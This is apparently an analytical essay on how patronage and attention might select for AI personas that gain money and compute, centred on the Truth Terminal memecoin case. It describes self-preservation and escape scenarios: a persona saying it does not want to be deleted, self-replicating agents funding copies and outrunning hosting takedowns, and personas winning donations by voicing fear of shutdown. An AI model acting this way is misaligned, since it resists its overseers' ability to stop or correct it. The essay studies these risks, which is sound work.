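# Human attention and patronage as the selection pressure on AI personas that acquire money and compute

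## What an AI persona is, what it costs to run and how people come to pay for it

An AI persona is a character that a language model plays, with a name, a recognisable voice and apparent aims that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Companies run most personas to do work, such as answering customers or writing code. A few personas have instead obtained money because people found them funny, flattering or moving, and sent gifts or bought things connected with them. The best known is Truth Terminal, an account on the social network X whose admirers made it very rich on paper.

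A persona stops running without computing power, which money can buy. If the personas people like receive more money, and that money pays to keep them running and to copy them, then human taste helps determine which personas exist, much as dog owners' taste has helped determine which dogs exist. Whether this is happening, and what sort of persona would result, are open questions. The answers depend first on what a persona consists of and who pays to run it.

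### The layers of a running persona

An underlying language model produces the persona's words and supplies its abilities. Training on large amounts of text teaches the model to predict what comes next, and since people wrote most of that text, the model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare the model to an author and the persona to a character in the author's story. They are writing mainly about the helpful assistant that AI companies train their models to play, and they are unsure how complete the picture is, since a model might have some agency of its own that no character accounts for. Just as an author can write many characters, one model can produce many personas at once. A different model can also take over an existing persona, as a new author can take over a character, though readers may notice the change.

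The persona definition is the layer above the model, and it makes the model play a particular character. It can be a prompt, a set of text files or fine-tuning (extra training on examples of how the character speaks). OpenClaw, an open-source framework that appeared in November 2025, uses text files. It turns a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps, such as browsing, posting or paying. *Agent runtime*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, lists the files. SOUL.md contains the persona, its tone and its boundaries. IDENTITY.md contains its name and an emoji, and AGENTS.md contains its operating instructions. USER.md describes the person the agent serves, and MEMORY.md holds the agent's long-term notes. When a session begins, the software adds the contents of these files to the text the model reads before it answers. The model is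 chosen in a separate setting, so the operator can change it without changing the persona definition.

*Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, 2026) estimates that the files that make one OpenClaw agent different from another total about 50 kilobytes, roughly the length of a long magazine article. A large model with 500 billion weights, the learned numbers that make it work, takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per weight, which is twenty million times as much. Anybody can email 50 kilobytes, but getting a terabyte out of an AI company's data centre is hard, and some companies have added safeguards against it. The agent's files do nothing, though, until somebody supplies a model to read them.

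In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a persona's conduct comes from its files and how much from the model. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents. When they changed only SOUL.md, the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 words to 261. When they changed only the model, it ranged from 92 to 216. Each setting had a single agent, and the tersest persona had instructions to speak rarely, so the first range partly measures how well a model follows an instruction about length. SOUL.md also affected other measurements. A persona with an argumentative SOUL.md asked questions and raised contradictions about three times as often as the default agent. A small file therefore shapes public behaviour, but a persona that moves to a different model will probably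 behave somewhat differently even with the same instructions.

The remaining layers are ordinary computing and an operator. Agent software runs on a server, passes the model's output to the tools and prompts the model at intervals. The agent needs accounts for email, social media and the model's provider, and perhaps a cryptocurrency wallet. The operator is the person or company that runs the persona and can edit or stop it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe a complete set-up in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave each of six OpenClaw agents a rented virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, an email account and a place on the chat service Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus. The software was supposed to prompt the model every half hour to work through a checklist.

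The agents nominally had a good deal of independence and could even rewrite their own instructions, but humans started most of what they did. The agents often got stuck during set-up and needed a lot of human help to open email accounts. Even when told to act autonomously, they tended to ask for more detailed instructions. The scheduling software was buggy and the models dated from early 2026, so this part of the account is the most likely to be out of date.

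Copying a persona takes few steps. eggsyntax imagines a user, Alice, who tells her agent BobClaw to make a copy of itself. BobClaw uses her login at a hosting company to rent a server, downloads the free OpenClaw software, transfers SOUL.md and the other files, and starts the program. Alice now pays for two BobClaws. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* gives much the same steps for moving an agent to a new machine. According to the same document, OpenClaw keeps passwords and access keys outside the persona's folder, so a copy of the character does not by itself have access to the original's accounts.

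### What the running costs are

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) divides an agent's running costs into model calls, outside tools, server rental and storage, transaction fees, and waste from failed attempts. The server can cost nothing, since eggsyntax notes that several hosting companies have free tiers that should be enough for a program this light. The cost of model calls is harder to avoid. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, for both the text a model reads and the text it writes. If the files describing an agent total fifty kilobytes of English, or about 12,000 tokens, and the model reads them all every half hour, it uses about 600,000 tokens a day before reading any messages, though discounts for repeated text reduce the cost. OpenClaw advises operators to keep the half-hourly checklist short for this reason.

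Qu and colleagues cite a cost of about one dollar an hour to run MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model, under certain configurations. Running it around the clock would cost $24 a day, or nearly $9,000 a year. An agent that sits idle between posts would cost far less, and a busy one on a top model could cost much more. A handful of generous admirers could cover bills of this size, but a persona with neither admirers nor customers needs an operator who is willing to keep paying.

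### Gifts, audiences and paid work

Patronage is money, computing power or labour that people give a persona because they like it, rather than in exchange for a useful service. A programmer who spends an unpaid weekend repairing a favourite bot is a patron in this sense, as is a passer-by who drops a coin into a street musician's case.

Attention income is any income that depends on having an audience, whether or not the person paying likes the recipient. A podcast's advertising revenue counts, for example, even if the advertiser doesn't like the show. For personas, attention income includes gifts, tips, subscriptions, advertising and purchases of memecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens with no use beyond speculation on a joke, a person or a trend. Buying a persona's memecoin in the hope of selling it at a profit counts because the purchase depends on the persona's fame, even though the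 buyer is hardly a patron.

Service income is money that buyers pay for work they want done. An agent can earn it by writing code, trading or taking freelance jobs. Someone buying a working program has little reason to care whether the agent that wrote it is charming.

The line between attention income and service income is blurry. A subscriber who pays to talk to a companion persona every evening is getting a service, but his money counts as attention income because it depends on his liking that character, and a duller persona on the same model could not replace it.

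### The claim as a chain

Fitness, in the evolutionary sense, is how well a variant persists and multiplies compared with others in the same population. eggsyntax points out that this definition is circular, since the agents that succeed in spreading are the ones that spread. But one can investigate which traits help an agent spread. These might be skill at planning, skill at getting money or something nobody has thought of.

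Selection is the change in a population that occurs when variants with different inherited traits leave different numbers of copies. For example, a population might start with fifty comic personas and fifty solemn ones. Admirers tip the comic ones, and their operators spend the tips on starting more copies. The solemn ones stop running as their operators get tired of paying for them. After a year nearly all the personas are comic, though none has changed its manner.

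Applied to patronage, the claim has four links:

1. Attention brings a persona money.
2. The money buys computing power.
3. The computing power keeps the persona running, or runs copies of it.
4. The copies inherit the traits that drew the attention.

Whether attention turns into money is entirely up to people. Somebody has to find the persona worth paying for, or expect that others will.

Qu and colleagues note that some services that sell access to language models, including OpenRouter, already accept cryptocurrency. A program with a wallet can therefore in principle pay for its own model calls, but whoever holds the keys to the wallet controls the money. If that is the operator, the money may go on servers or on the operator's personal expenses.

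Running and copying are technical too, until a company intervenes. Hosting firms, model providers and payment services can each try to cut an agent off, with varying success. Inheritance is the most mechanical step, because a copy of a text file is identical to the original. But operators edit the files and swap the underlying model, and an agent with permission to write to its own files can change what its copies will inherit.

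Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for a system that would earn money, pay for its own upkeep and launch copies of itself, all without human help. They consider this a near-term possibility but acknowledge that human operators typically supplied the resources that agents ran on in April 2026. Their examples of earning are mostly work, such as freelance projects and trading. If the agent received gifts instead, the process would be the chain described above.

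### Two early forms of the idea

The idea of software that pays its own running costs predates language models. In *autonomous agents*, a message to the cypherpunks mailing list, Back (1998) proposed a market in processor time, bandwidth and disk space where programs would have to fund their own distribution. The programs could send their profits back to their creators or use them to spread.

*StorJ* (Maxwell, 6 December 2011) is an essay that works out a concrete case using Bitcoin, then a new currency. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent*, a user named julz had the idea first, in a 2011 forum post, and Maxwell elaborated on it in the same discussion. His essay describes a program, also called StorJ, that stores files. A customer sends enough bitcoin for a day's hosting and one download, then sends the file, and the program charges each day of storage and each byte of traffic against the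 balance. The program rents its own server out of its revenue, and when it can afford a second server, it rents one and starts a copy of itself there.

Maxwell recognised that a program in 2011 could not work out how to live on an unfamiliar hosting service, so he had it buy that knowledge from a human, who offers a script for the new host and puts up the starting costs. The parent program tests the copy, sends it customers and takes a share of its profits. Once the copy has proved viable, the parent repays the human with interest and gives the copy control of itself. Each round of copying can introduce new code, so the copies may differ, and because each sets its prices by its own costs, some will undercut others. In the Bitcoin Wiki version, a copy that fails to break even runs out of money, and the hosting company deletes its account and the program with it. All of the income comes from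 selling storage, which customers can want without being fond of the program.

Plantoid, a project that the artist Primavera De Filippi began in 2015, depends on people liking it enough to give it money. The first Plantoid was a welded metal flower with a Bitcoin wallet, which an art group exhibited under the name Okhaos. CoinDesk's *This Robot Plant Needs You and Bitcoin to Reproduce* explains that people "feed" the sculpture by sending it bitcoin, and its leaves unfurl as the balance grows. At a certain threshold it signals that it is ready to reproduce, and a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold and pay out funds) is to commission artists to build another. The artists receive a share of the tips to their sculpture and a cut from all of its descendants, so they have a reason to make it attractive. Myers (2015), in *Plantoid*, likened paying the sculpture to patronage,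 crowdfunding or tipping, since the people who pay do not come to own it.

The project page that Myers quotes suggested a threshold of perhaps $1,000 for the first Plantoid. In the weeks after its debut, it received $3.38 in online tips, by CoinDesk's count. The commissioning was also meant to run on the Ethereum blockchain, whose contracts could not yet manage the bitcoin that admirers gave.

The project continued all the same. Gazelli Art House's *Plantoid14* dates that sculpture to 2023, though this does not show that gifts to earlier Plantoids paid for it. By 2024 feeding had also become less like a gift. Sotheby's *'Bespoke Seedling of an Imagined Future' from Plantoid 15* describes a sculpture that gives whoever feeds it a digital "seed", a collectible token, and estimates the seed on offer at $7,000 to $10,000.

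In a later experiment that made the evolution explicit, Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami built small programs that sell pictures of themselves (*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, 2024, written two years earlier). A program that collects enough money makes a copy with random changes to its appearance and behaviour, so the popular ones should leave more offspring. The programs could not act unprompted, and people earned a small reward for triggering them. The population reached 225, but this was on a test network, where the currency has no value, so nobody had to spend real money on a picture.

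## Truth Terminal, the persona that raised a fortune

Truth Terminal's fans gave it tokens they could have sold for dollars. The gifts that made it rich began to arrive in October 2024. The experiment that produced the character had started seven months earlier and was not an attempt to raise money.

### From the Infinite Backrooms to X

Andy Ayrey is an artist and web designer in New Zealand who likes to see what language models write when they stop acting like polite assistants. On 19 March 2024, according to *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a timeline from the cryptocurrency news site Blockworks, he launched Infinite Backrooms, a project in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talked to each other. According to Dodge (2025), in the online magazine Pirate Wires, Ayrey primed one copy with themes such as consciousness and self-awareness. He prompted the other to simulate a computer,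 which got it out of its usual assistant role. The conversations, about 9,000 in all, ran automatically. Ayrey told Dodge that in roughly a third of them, the models ended up discussing ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism.

In one conversation the two copies invented a mock religion about "goatse", an obscene photograph that early internet shock sites made infamous. Ayrey thought the joke would spread. On 20 April he published a spoof research paper about it, with Claude as co-author.

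Ayrey then tried to build a model that talked like him, so that it could take his place in the endless conversation with Claude. He fine-tuned Llama 70b, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, on his own chats with Claude. In an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he said the training data came to perhaps 500 megabytes. Because of a mistake in his code, most of the examples came from moments when he had said something that made Claude refuse, so the model learned mainly from Ayrey at his most provocative. Dodge describes the result as a nihilistic, attention-seeking, teenage version of him. It talked about sex a great deal and wrote that it did not want to be deleted. Ayrey kept this accidental character, which people later paid for, because it made him laugh.

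Ayrey gave the model an account on X. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, and the Blockworks timeline both date the account's first post to 17 June 2024, though Dodge puts the launch in July. The account posted obscene jokes, scraps of philosophy and remarks about "memetic fitness", or how well an idea spreads from person to person. It had a few dozen followers when Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, followed it.

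### Andreessen's grant

Andreessen gave his account on his firm's podcast that October, and ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024) provides a translated transcript. He found the posts very funny and at first suspected that Ayrey was a gifted comedian writing them himself. Ayrey then sent him long logs of the model's conversations, which convinced him that the model really wrote that way.

Truth Terminal and Andreessen negotiated in public on 8 and 9 July, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. Truth Terminal announced that it was talking to Andreessen about him buying and releasing it. It said it was not for sale and wanted a "mandate" that people would respect its intentions. Andreessen replied that he had thought it wanted to buy him. He then suggested a grant instead of an investment and asked what it needed. Truth Terminal asked for its own processor, without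 naming a price, as well as $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security in case it became less able to make money. Andreessen called the terms acceptable and sent $50,000 in bitcoin.

These requests are weak evidence of a plan, because a model playing an AI that longs for freedom will naturally ask for its own computer, whether or not it has a settled use for one. The persona's stated purposes also varied with the audience. Walker (2024), in *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*, reports that the persona also talked of setting up a chat server and paying humans to help it. When Walker's publication asked about the money, the persona replied that it would make Ayrey sing silly songs about goatse and then get him elected prime minister of New Zealand.

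Andreessen described one purchase made with the grant. Truth Terminal could write jokes but not make pictures, so it "negotiated" with Ayrey, who took $1,000 and connected it to an image generator. The account then began posting pictures too. Patronage had bought the persona a new ability, though the seller was its own operator. By late October the remaining $49,000 was apparently unspent.

### The GOAT memecoin

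During the negotiation, Truth Terminal had also mentioned a plan to launch a token and sell it only to people who had interacted with it enough. Squiffs, in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, reports that users began replying to the account in the hope of qualifying, but that this activity slowly died down. Lazar, a philosopher who had followed the account since it started, admits in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (2024) to having grown a bit bored of it by the autumn.

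Interest returned because of people who had no connection with Ayrey. X is full of bots that look for popular jokes and promote new memecoins named after them. Truth Terminal had been posting about a coming species of goatse called "Goatseus Maximus". On 10 October, an unknown person launched a token of that name (GOAT) on pump.fun, a website for creating memecoins on the Solana blockchain. Somebody on X then told the persona that it needed some GOAT to be "in this with us" and asked for a Solana address to send it to (quoted in Moneycessity's *This AI Just CHANGED Investing FOREVER*). The account replied with an address and received about 1.93 million tokens as a gift.

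Traders who already owned GOAT pressed the persona to talk about it. The persona then endorsed it as "a funny meme that has people excited", in words quoted by Squiffs. GOAT's total market value rose from $4,000 at launch to $19 million by the time Squiffs wrote, and passed $500 million within ten days, according to the technology news site The Information. Dodge puts the peak at $1.3 billion, and the token later lost most of that value.

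The memecoin's price plummeted early on when somebody noticed a spelling mistake in one of Truth Terminal's posts and took it as proof that a human was writing them. Language models can make spelling mistakes too, as Lazar points out, and the price recovered. The joke would have been just as funny from a human author, so some holders must have been paying because they believed an AI had written it, or because they expected other buyers to believe it. Blockworks similarly observes that traders with millions of memecoins to choose from could justify picking this one because AIs had spent months producing the story behind it.

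### What the wallet was worth

Reports from October 2024 disagree widely about how rich Truth Terminal was. Ettinger, in the Daily Dot, valued its wallet at nearly half a million dollars. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* reported more than $500,000, and Blockworks' *Thursday partially sentient mailbag* reported $1.5 million in GOAT alone. Changes in the value of GOAT explain most of the disagreement.

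| When, in October 2024 | Value of all GOAT | Value of the wallet | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October | $150 million | about $300,000 | Know Your Meme |
| The week after the endorsement | just under $300 million | over $500,000 | Blockworks |
| 20 October | about $520 million, at $0.52 a token | $1 million | Lazar |
| 24 October | $750 million | about $1.5 million, GOAT only | Blockworks |

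In every row, the wallet is worth about 0.2% of the value of all GOAT, because people had given it that share of the tokens. On 20 October the price of a token reached 52 cents, and the persona became a millionaire without doing anything further.

The gift may have cost little. There were roughly a billion tokens, so the persona's 1.93 million were worth about $8 at the launch valuation of $4,000 and about $37,000 at a valuation of $19 million. Nearly all of the million dollars came from the later rise in price, which the persona's own posts helped to cause.

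GOAT was only part of the fortune. At its peak market value of $1.3 billion, 1.93 million GOAT tokens were worth about $2.5 million, so any larger figure has to include other tokens. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* counted more than 300 kinds in the wallet by late October, most of them without any real value. The largest holding was then SCOOP. Enthusiasts had found a passage in the Infinite Backrooms logs that sketched a token of that name, in which the speaker wanted to keep half of the supply. They created the token and sent Truth Terminal half. That half was worth over $7 million in the morning and $4.4 million later the same day.

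These are paper values. A token's market value is the price of the latest trade multiplied by the number of tokens, which is a poor guide to what a large holder could get by selling. Lazar thought that by 25 October enough people were trading GOAT for the persona to sell its share and get a good part of the quoted sum. That is plausible for 0.2% of a busy market, but not for SCOOP, because trying to sell half of all the tokens at once would have destroyed the price.

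### How much Ayrey decided

Press accounts from the time often describe Truth Terminal as autonomous. The podcast page by Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), *Truth Terminal*, says the account generates its posts independently, and Squiffs's article opens by calling it "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence". Ayrey describes it as less autonomous than these accounts do.

Ayrey had the model produce several continuations of the same text, or "branches", and continue from the ones with something new in them. "I select branches on this," he told Agnew. He also chose which of other people's posts the account would answer. Before posting the output, he read it to remove racism and what he called "infohazards", but left in the sexual material. He insisted that the posts were the model's own, which was true in the sense that he did not write them, but nothing appeared on X unless he posted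 it.

Choosing which drafts to post can change how a persona comes across. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one draft in ten is funny. An account that posts its first draft will be funny 10% of the time, but a person with good taste who picks the best of ten drafts will have a funny one to post about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). Followers of a curated account are clearly judging the model and the curator together. The *Thursday partially sentient mailbag* describes a rough test of this. Ayrey had trained another bot on the same data and let anyone talk to it directly. The mailbag's writer tried it and did not find the conversation particularly engaging. This is one person's impression, and chatting is different from posting, but it fits his view that Truth Terminal's stream of consciousness would be incomprehensible without Ayrey's curation. Ayrey dismissed the curation as an unimportant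 detail.

Ayrey played an even larger role in handling the money, since the model could not sign transactions. When it gave Andreessen a bitcoin address in July, Ayrey had to remove the stray word "reflections" from the end. Andreessen said on his podcast that sending money to the bot was the same as sending it to Ayrey. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* concludes that a venture capitalist simply gave money to a human, and that both men played up the robot for fun. It adds that Ayrey could change the code or shut the persona down at any time.

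It is less clear who prompted the endorsement of GOAT. The Information says the bot began promoting the token without prompting from Ayrey. Blockworks suspects that the token's creator brought it to the persona's attention, and raises the possibility that Ayrey then encouraged the promotion. Lazar notes that Ayrey had hinted in August at doing something of the kind, though Protos reports that he said neither he nor the persona had created GOAT. The simplest account that fits the reports is that traders introduced the subject, the model wrote the endorsements, and Ayrey allowed them to be posted. He also had money at stake, since BeInCrypto reports that by late October he personally held 1.25 million GOAT, worth over $800,000, some of which he planned to give to friends and AI researchers.

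Protos goes too far in treating the persona as little more than Ayrey's storytelling. Ayrey did not invent the goatse religion, and he says the model talked him into things "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". If so, he was also its first patron, and was already running its account when Andreessen offered the grant.

### Patrons, advertisers and an audience

A practical way to tell patronage from advertising is to ask whether the giver would still have paid if Truth Terminal could not have promoted anything.

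Andreessen very probably would have. ChainCatcher's *a16z founder comments on the birth of GOAT* quotes his statement that the money was an unconditional personal research grant and that he held no GOAT and had no financial interest in it. He had considered offering an investment but decided that a random bot with no coherent business plan was not worth one. On the podcast he complained that commercial chatbots sound like the most annoying of schoolteachers, and he praised the hobbyists trying to make models funnier. His firm had been giving people like them small research grants. So he was supporting a cause he believed in as well as a character that amused him, as patrons of the arts have often done.

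Most of the people who sent tokens to Truth Terminal probably would not have done so if nobody had been watching its wallet. Anyone can look up what a public crypto wallet contains, and many people were looking at this one. A trader promoting a new coin could send some there so that onlookers would see its name, and the persona might even mention it. Blockworks compares the wallet to a billboard and calls the gifts "cheap advertising".

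The GOAT gift was a more personal version of the same thing. The sender told the persona that it needed tokens to be "in this with us", which gave a well-known figure a stake in the product, much as a drinks company might give shares to a singer. SCOOP is harder to classify. Its creators had found the idea by reading through the logs of an obscure experiment and had followed the instructions exactly, which looks like devotion, but they also stood to profit if the persona took up the token. Dodge describes the people who made tokens in the persona's honour as a mix of scammers and fans, and some were doubtless both.

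People who bought GOAT on the market paid the tokens' sellers, not Truth Terminal. Their purchases benefited the persona only by raising the price of the GOAT it already held.

Truth Terminal had 63,400 followers when Ettinger wrote and 113,000 when Blockworks published its timeline, and their attention was what made its mentions valuable to traders. A few also offered labour. Conor Grogan, a director at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, volunteered to help set up a secure wallet, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the exchange, offered to help the persona become truly autonomous.

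Patronage was a small part of the fortune by value. Andreessen's $50,000 was about a twentieth of what the wallet's GOAT was worth on 20 October. His support may have mattered more than the amount suggests, because The Information credits his posts with drawing attention to the account before GOAT launched. But Dodge says the crypto world found the account almost immediately, so traders might have arrived without Andreessen.

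### What the money did to the persona

The model read some of the replies to its posts, and they influenced what it wrote next. Once traders were constantly sending it pitches, its drafts filled up with them. "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling," Ayrey said, according to Squiffs, and added that he would have to rethink how the account handled mentions. The model once posted about a token after somebody threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave.

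The promotion was still lucrative. Fartcoin, another token inspired by Truth Terminal's posts, reached a market value of $2.4 billion in January 2025, and Dodge describes the persona as a multi-millionaire. Ayrey nevertheless built a filter that reduced its dealings with crypto, which an operator who cared only about income would have had little reason to do. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey later sold the persona's Fartcoin privately, on condition that the new owners hold the tokens responsibly.

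In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation through which human custodians help the persona enter into contracts. By March his research lab, Upward Spiral, was trying to teach it kinder values, partly by having it talk on a forum with people who study AI consciousness and child development. Ayrey told Dodge that it had become sweeter in many of these conversations, and that it kept offering to give him all its memecoin money.

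## Three views of what patronage produces

Truth Terminal is only one case, and people disagree about what it is an early example of. It might be a crude early version of software that earns enough to cover its own expenses. It might be a new kind of entertainer whose owner and fans do all the planning. Or it might be a curiosity that agents with ordinary jobs will soon overshadow.

The three views can be called the seed-money view, the performer view and the worker view. Each is a composite of arguments from different people, few of whom were asking what patronage in particular leads to. Some were worried about software that spreads like a virus, and others about people who grow attached to chatbots. Several would probably accept parts of more than one view.

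### Seed money for independent agents

The most explicit version comes from investors. In *A few of the things we're excited about in crypto (2025)*, a list of ideas from the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz, Boneh, Broner and colleagues describe a "decentralized autonomous chatbot". It would build a following with entertaining or informative posts, earn money from that audience and manage its savings in cryptocurrency. The program and the keys to its wallet would sit in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read, so nobody else could spend the money. They think it could become "the first truly autonomous billion-dollar entity" if it ran on many computers that no single company controlled.

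The firm invests in crypto companies, so it has an interest in making this future sound likely. The proposal also leaves out how a chatbot that is good at posting would become good at anything else.

*Personality Self-Replicators* gives a fuller account of how an agent might turn money into ability, though eggsyntax was not writing mainly about entertainers. Agents have already tried to fund themselves through prediction markets, gig work, job applications and many token launches. They could also provide entertainment, run scams or ask for donations. Many attempts fail, and it is hard to tell how many succeed, partly because some people benefit from exaggerating success, such as anyone selling the PDF about how to make money with OpenClaw. The rest of the argument applies to money from any of these sources, as long as it pays for a server and a model.

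Two kinds of optimisation would then act on the agents at once. Each agent solves problems, so if a hosting company closes its account, it looks for another host. The population also evolves, and a mutation can be as small as a line that an agent adds to its own notes. eggsyntax expects agents to become better at surviving over time and more inclined to try, within the limits of the underlying model's abilities.

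Older replicators have only some of these advantages. A computer virus copies itself easily but cannot reason about obstacles, and a meme needs people to pass it on. An agent made of small text files would combine easy copying with problem-solving, and each could help the other. Biological evolution depends on chance mutations, but an agent could identify its own mistakes and correct them in its next copy. The closest analogy eggsyntax can think of is the way evolution and culture interact in humans.

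This still does not explain why patrons who pay for jokes would end up with competent agents. The best explanation is that personas that manage their money well last longer. Suppose two equally funny personas each receive $10,000. One uses an expensive model for everything and spends $100 a day, so its money lasts 100 days. The other saves the expensive model for its best posts and spends $25 a day, so its money lasts 400 days. The second is more likely to still be around to receive another gift, even though its admirers never judged how it managed money. But this only works if the persona does its own spending. If an operator pays the bills, the same process selects for thrifty operators.

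Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents soon because they think all the parts already exist. A program can hold a cryptocurrency wallet, rent a server, earn some money, and test and install its own updates. The remaining task is to make these parts work together reliably for a long time. Agents are becoming more reliable and gaining more ways to earn.

They acknowledge that in April 2026 there was little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. They cite a 2025 success rate of 2.5% for leading agents on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects.

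Qu and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that a developer might not want to give up control of a profitable agent. They reply that developers lose income when platforms suspend accounts or change their rules, so an agent that depends less on any one platform may earn more over time. Other people might release an independent agent just to see what happens. Another objection is that running costs will exceed income. They answer that an agent needs to be profitable only at some narrow task, or only some of the time. An agent with intermittent profits needs savings to cover its costs between them, which a patron's gift could supply.

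Qu and colleagues concede that cloud companies and regulators could make such agents rare, but they don't think anybody can rule them out, and they argue that even a few could matter, as early malware did. This modest claim would be true if a few dozen self-funding agents existed in obscure parts of the internet, and it gives no particular reason to expect that the successful ones will have started as entertainers. They cite Truth Terminal as an early chatbot that managed its own social media account and wallet, but this overstates its independence, since Ayrey chose the posts and handled the transactions. They also consider today's crypto agents fragile because most get their income only from memecoins, and a change in one platform's rules could end it.

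One commenter on eggsyntax's post gave even odds of seeing the first self-replicating agents by the end of 2026 and expected them to reproduce as many insects do, with large numbers of offspring, each given little money. Suppose an agent owns one unit of the cryptocurrency ether, which the commenter values at about 500 million tokens of model use. It could give all of it to one copy or split it among a hundred, with enough for 5 million tokens each. Current agents are easy to trick out of their money, so a hundred copies are safer, because a thief who empties one wallet leaves 99 others unless the same trick works on all of them. The commenter expects these agents to be barely competent and to live mostly on small crypto scams.

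Another commenter, who was running an OpenClaw agent for research, doubted that such an agent would start any of this on its own. The agent kept asking for permission, even for things its user wanted. The commenter blamed the training of the commercial model behind it, not a lack of intelligence, and expected the danger to grow once models with downloadable weights were equally capable, because anyone can retrain those. eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm from self-replicating agents in 2026 at below 20%, excluding scams that humans start.

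If the seed-money view is right, personas should convert gifts into computing power without a human approving each purchase. They should get better at retaining money across generations, and some should find income unrelated to their original audience. The strongest evidence would be a persona that kept running after its operator had walked away and started new copies faster than hosting companies removed the old ones, which is the condition Qu and colleagues set for a line of agents to persist.

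### Performers who depend on people

For the BBC article *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, Walker interviewed two sceptics. One was Fabian Stelzer, a cognitive scientist who founded a platform for building AI agents. He compares the interest in Truth Terminal to "an audience wanting to suspend their disbelief". He thinks people are pretending that such characters are more real than they are, and that this is good practice for a time, near or distant, when the characters may be real.

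Similarly, a theatregoer can weep at Hamlet's death without believing that anyone has died, and somebody can send coins to a bot that pleads for its freedom without believing that it is a prisoner. If patrons enjoy the pretence, a persona only has to seem independent. Real independence might even spoil the performance, because no human would be choosing the best jokes.

Not everyone in the audience was pretending, since the traders who sold GOAT over a spelling mistake cared whether the author was really an AI. But an AI that wrote its own jokes would have satisfied them, even if it couldn't rent a server.

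Stelzer also argues that today's models do not want anything and are "kind of dead" when nobody is prompting them. This is a less persuasive reason to expect dependence. Software can prompt a model every half hour with no human present. If an agent reliably keeps its server bill paid, the server keeps running whether or not the agent wants it to. For similar reasons, eggsyntax writes of "quasi-goals" and leaves open whether a language model can have real ones.

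The other sceptic, Kevin Munger, is a political scientist who studies the internet. He thinks Truth Terminal suggests that people will soon use these tools "to convince people to send their owners money". He expects cybercriminals to be the first to force AIs on the public, though Walker adds that this is not an accusation against Ayrey.

If Munger is right, a persona raises money for somebody else, as a charity's mascot does. Owners would keep and copy the personas that made them the most money, so there could still be plenty of selection, but they would have no reason to give the personas control of the money. Ayrey describes a more equal relationship with his persona. He told Walker that once people began to give it money, his "very poorly behaved dog" was in a sense walking him, though he still approved its posts.

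A persona that depends on people can still last a long time if the people do the planning. Lopez describes this in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), after looking through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit. From about April 2025, many users of OpenAI's model GPT-4o came to believe that they had "awakened" their chatbot. The characters were strikingly alike. Lopez calls them Spiral Personas because they treated the spiral as a mystical symbol.

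Many of the users then took on projects for their persona. They spread prompts to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. They saved files that could restore their own persona, and set up websites and forums for it. Some published long manifestos, often in the hope that future models would be trained on them, and others campaigned for AI rights. Lopez thinks most of them were not the sort of people who would otherwise have started such projects.

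This is patronage in the form of labour. The users supplied the accounts, hosting and persistence, which a chatbot in a browser window lacks. Lopez calls the harmful cases parasitic and notes that parasites in nature usually don't intend anything. That fits the performer view, but Lopez also treats the persona as an agent with its own interests and describes it as orchestrating the projects. Lopez found only a few transcripts of the private conversations, so it is often unclear whether the user or the persona first suggested a project.

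Douglas, in *Persona Parasitology* (2026), argues that planning may not matter. He distinguishes the persona from the pattern of information that spreads, which can exist in both people and models. Like a virus, the pattern can't act by itself, and the persona is more like a symptom of it. A persona might therefore sincerely hope for peaceful coexistence with humans while the pattern behind it harms them as it spreads. Patterns might also spread better if the personas they produce suffer or appear to.

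The same argument applies to money. Suppose that some versions of a persona tell their followers they are afraid of being switched off, and that these versions receive more donations. If the donations pay for more copies, frightened personas will become common, even if none of them works out that fear is profitable.

The campaign to save GPT-4o shows how much admirers will do for a model that did nothing to organise them. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. So many objected that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that the company had heard them, and OpenAI kept the older model online for longer. By February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), some users were trying to train their own version at home using the original.

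The campaigners had mixed reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes an analysis of 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 13% mentioned relying on GPT-4o for practical tasks, and about 27% expressed an emotional attachment. People who join a campaign are not typical users, so these figures do not show how common such attachment is among all users. GPT-4o is also an underlying model rather than a single persona, although many users thought of it as somebody they knew. The campaigners could only ask OpenAI to keep the model online, because the company made that decision.

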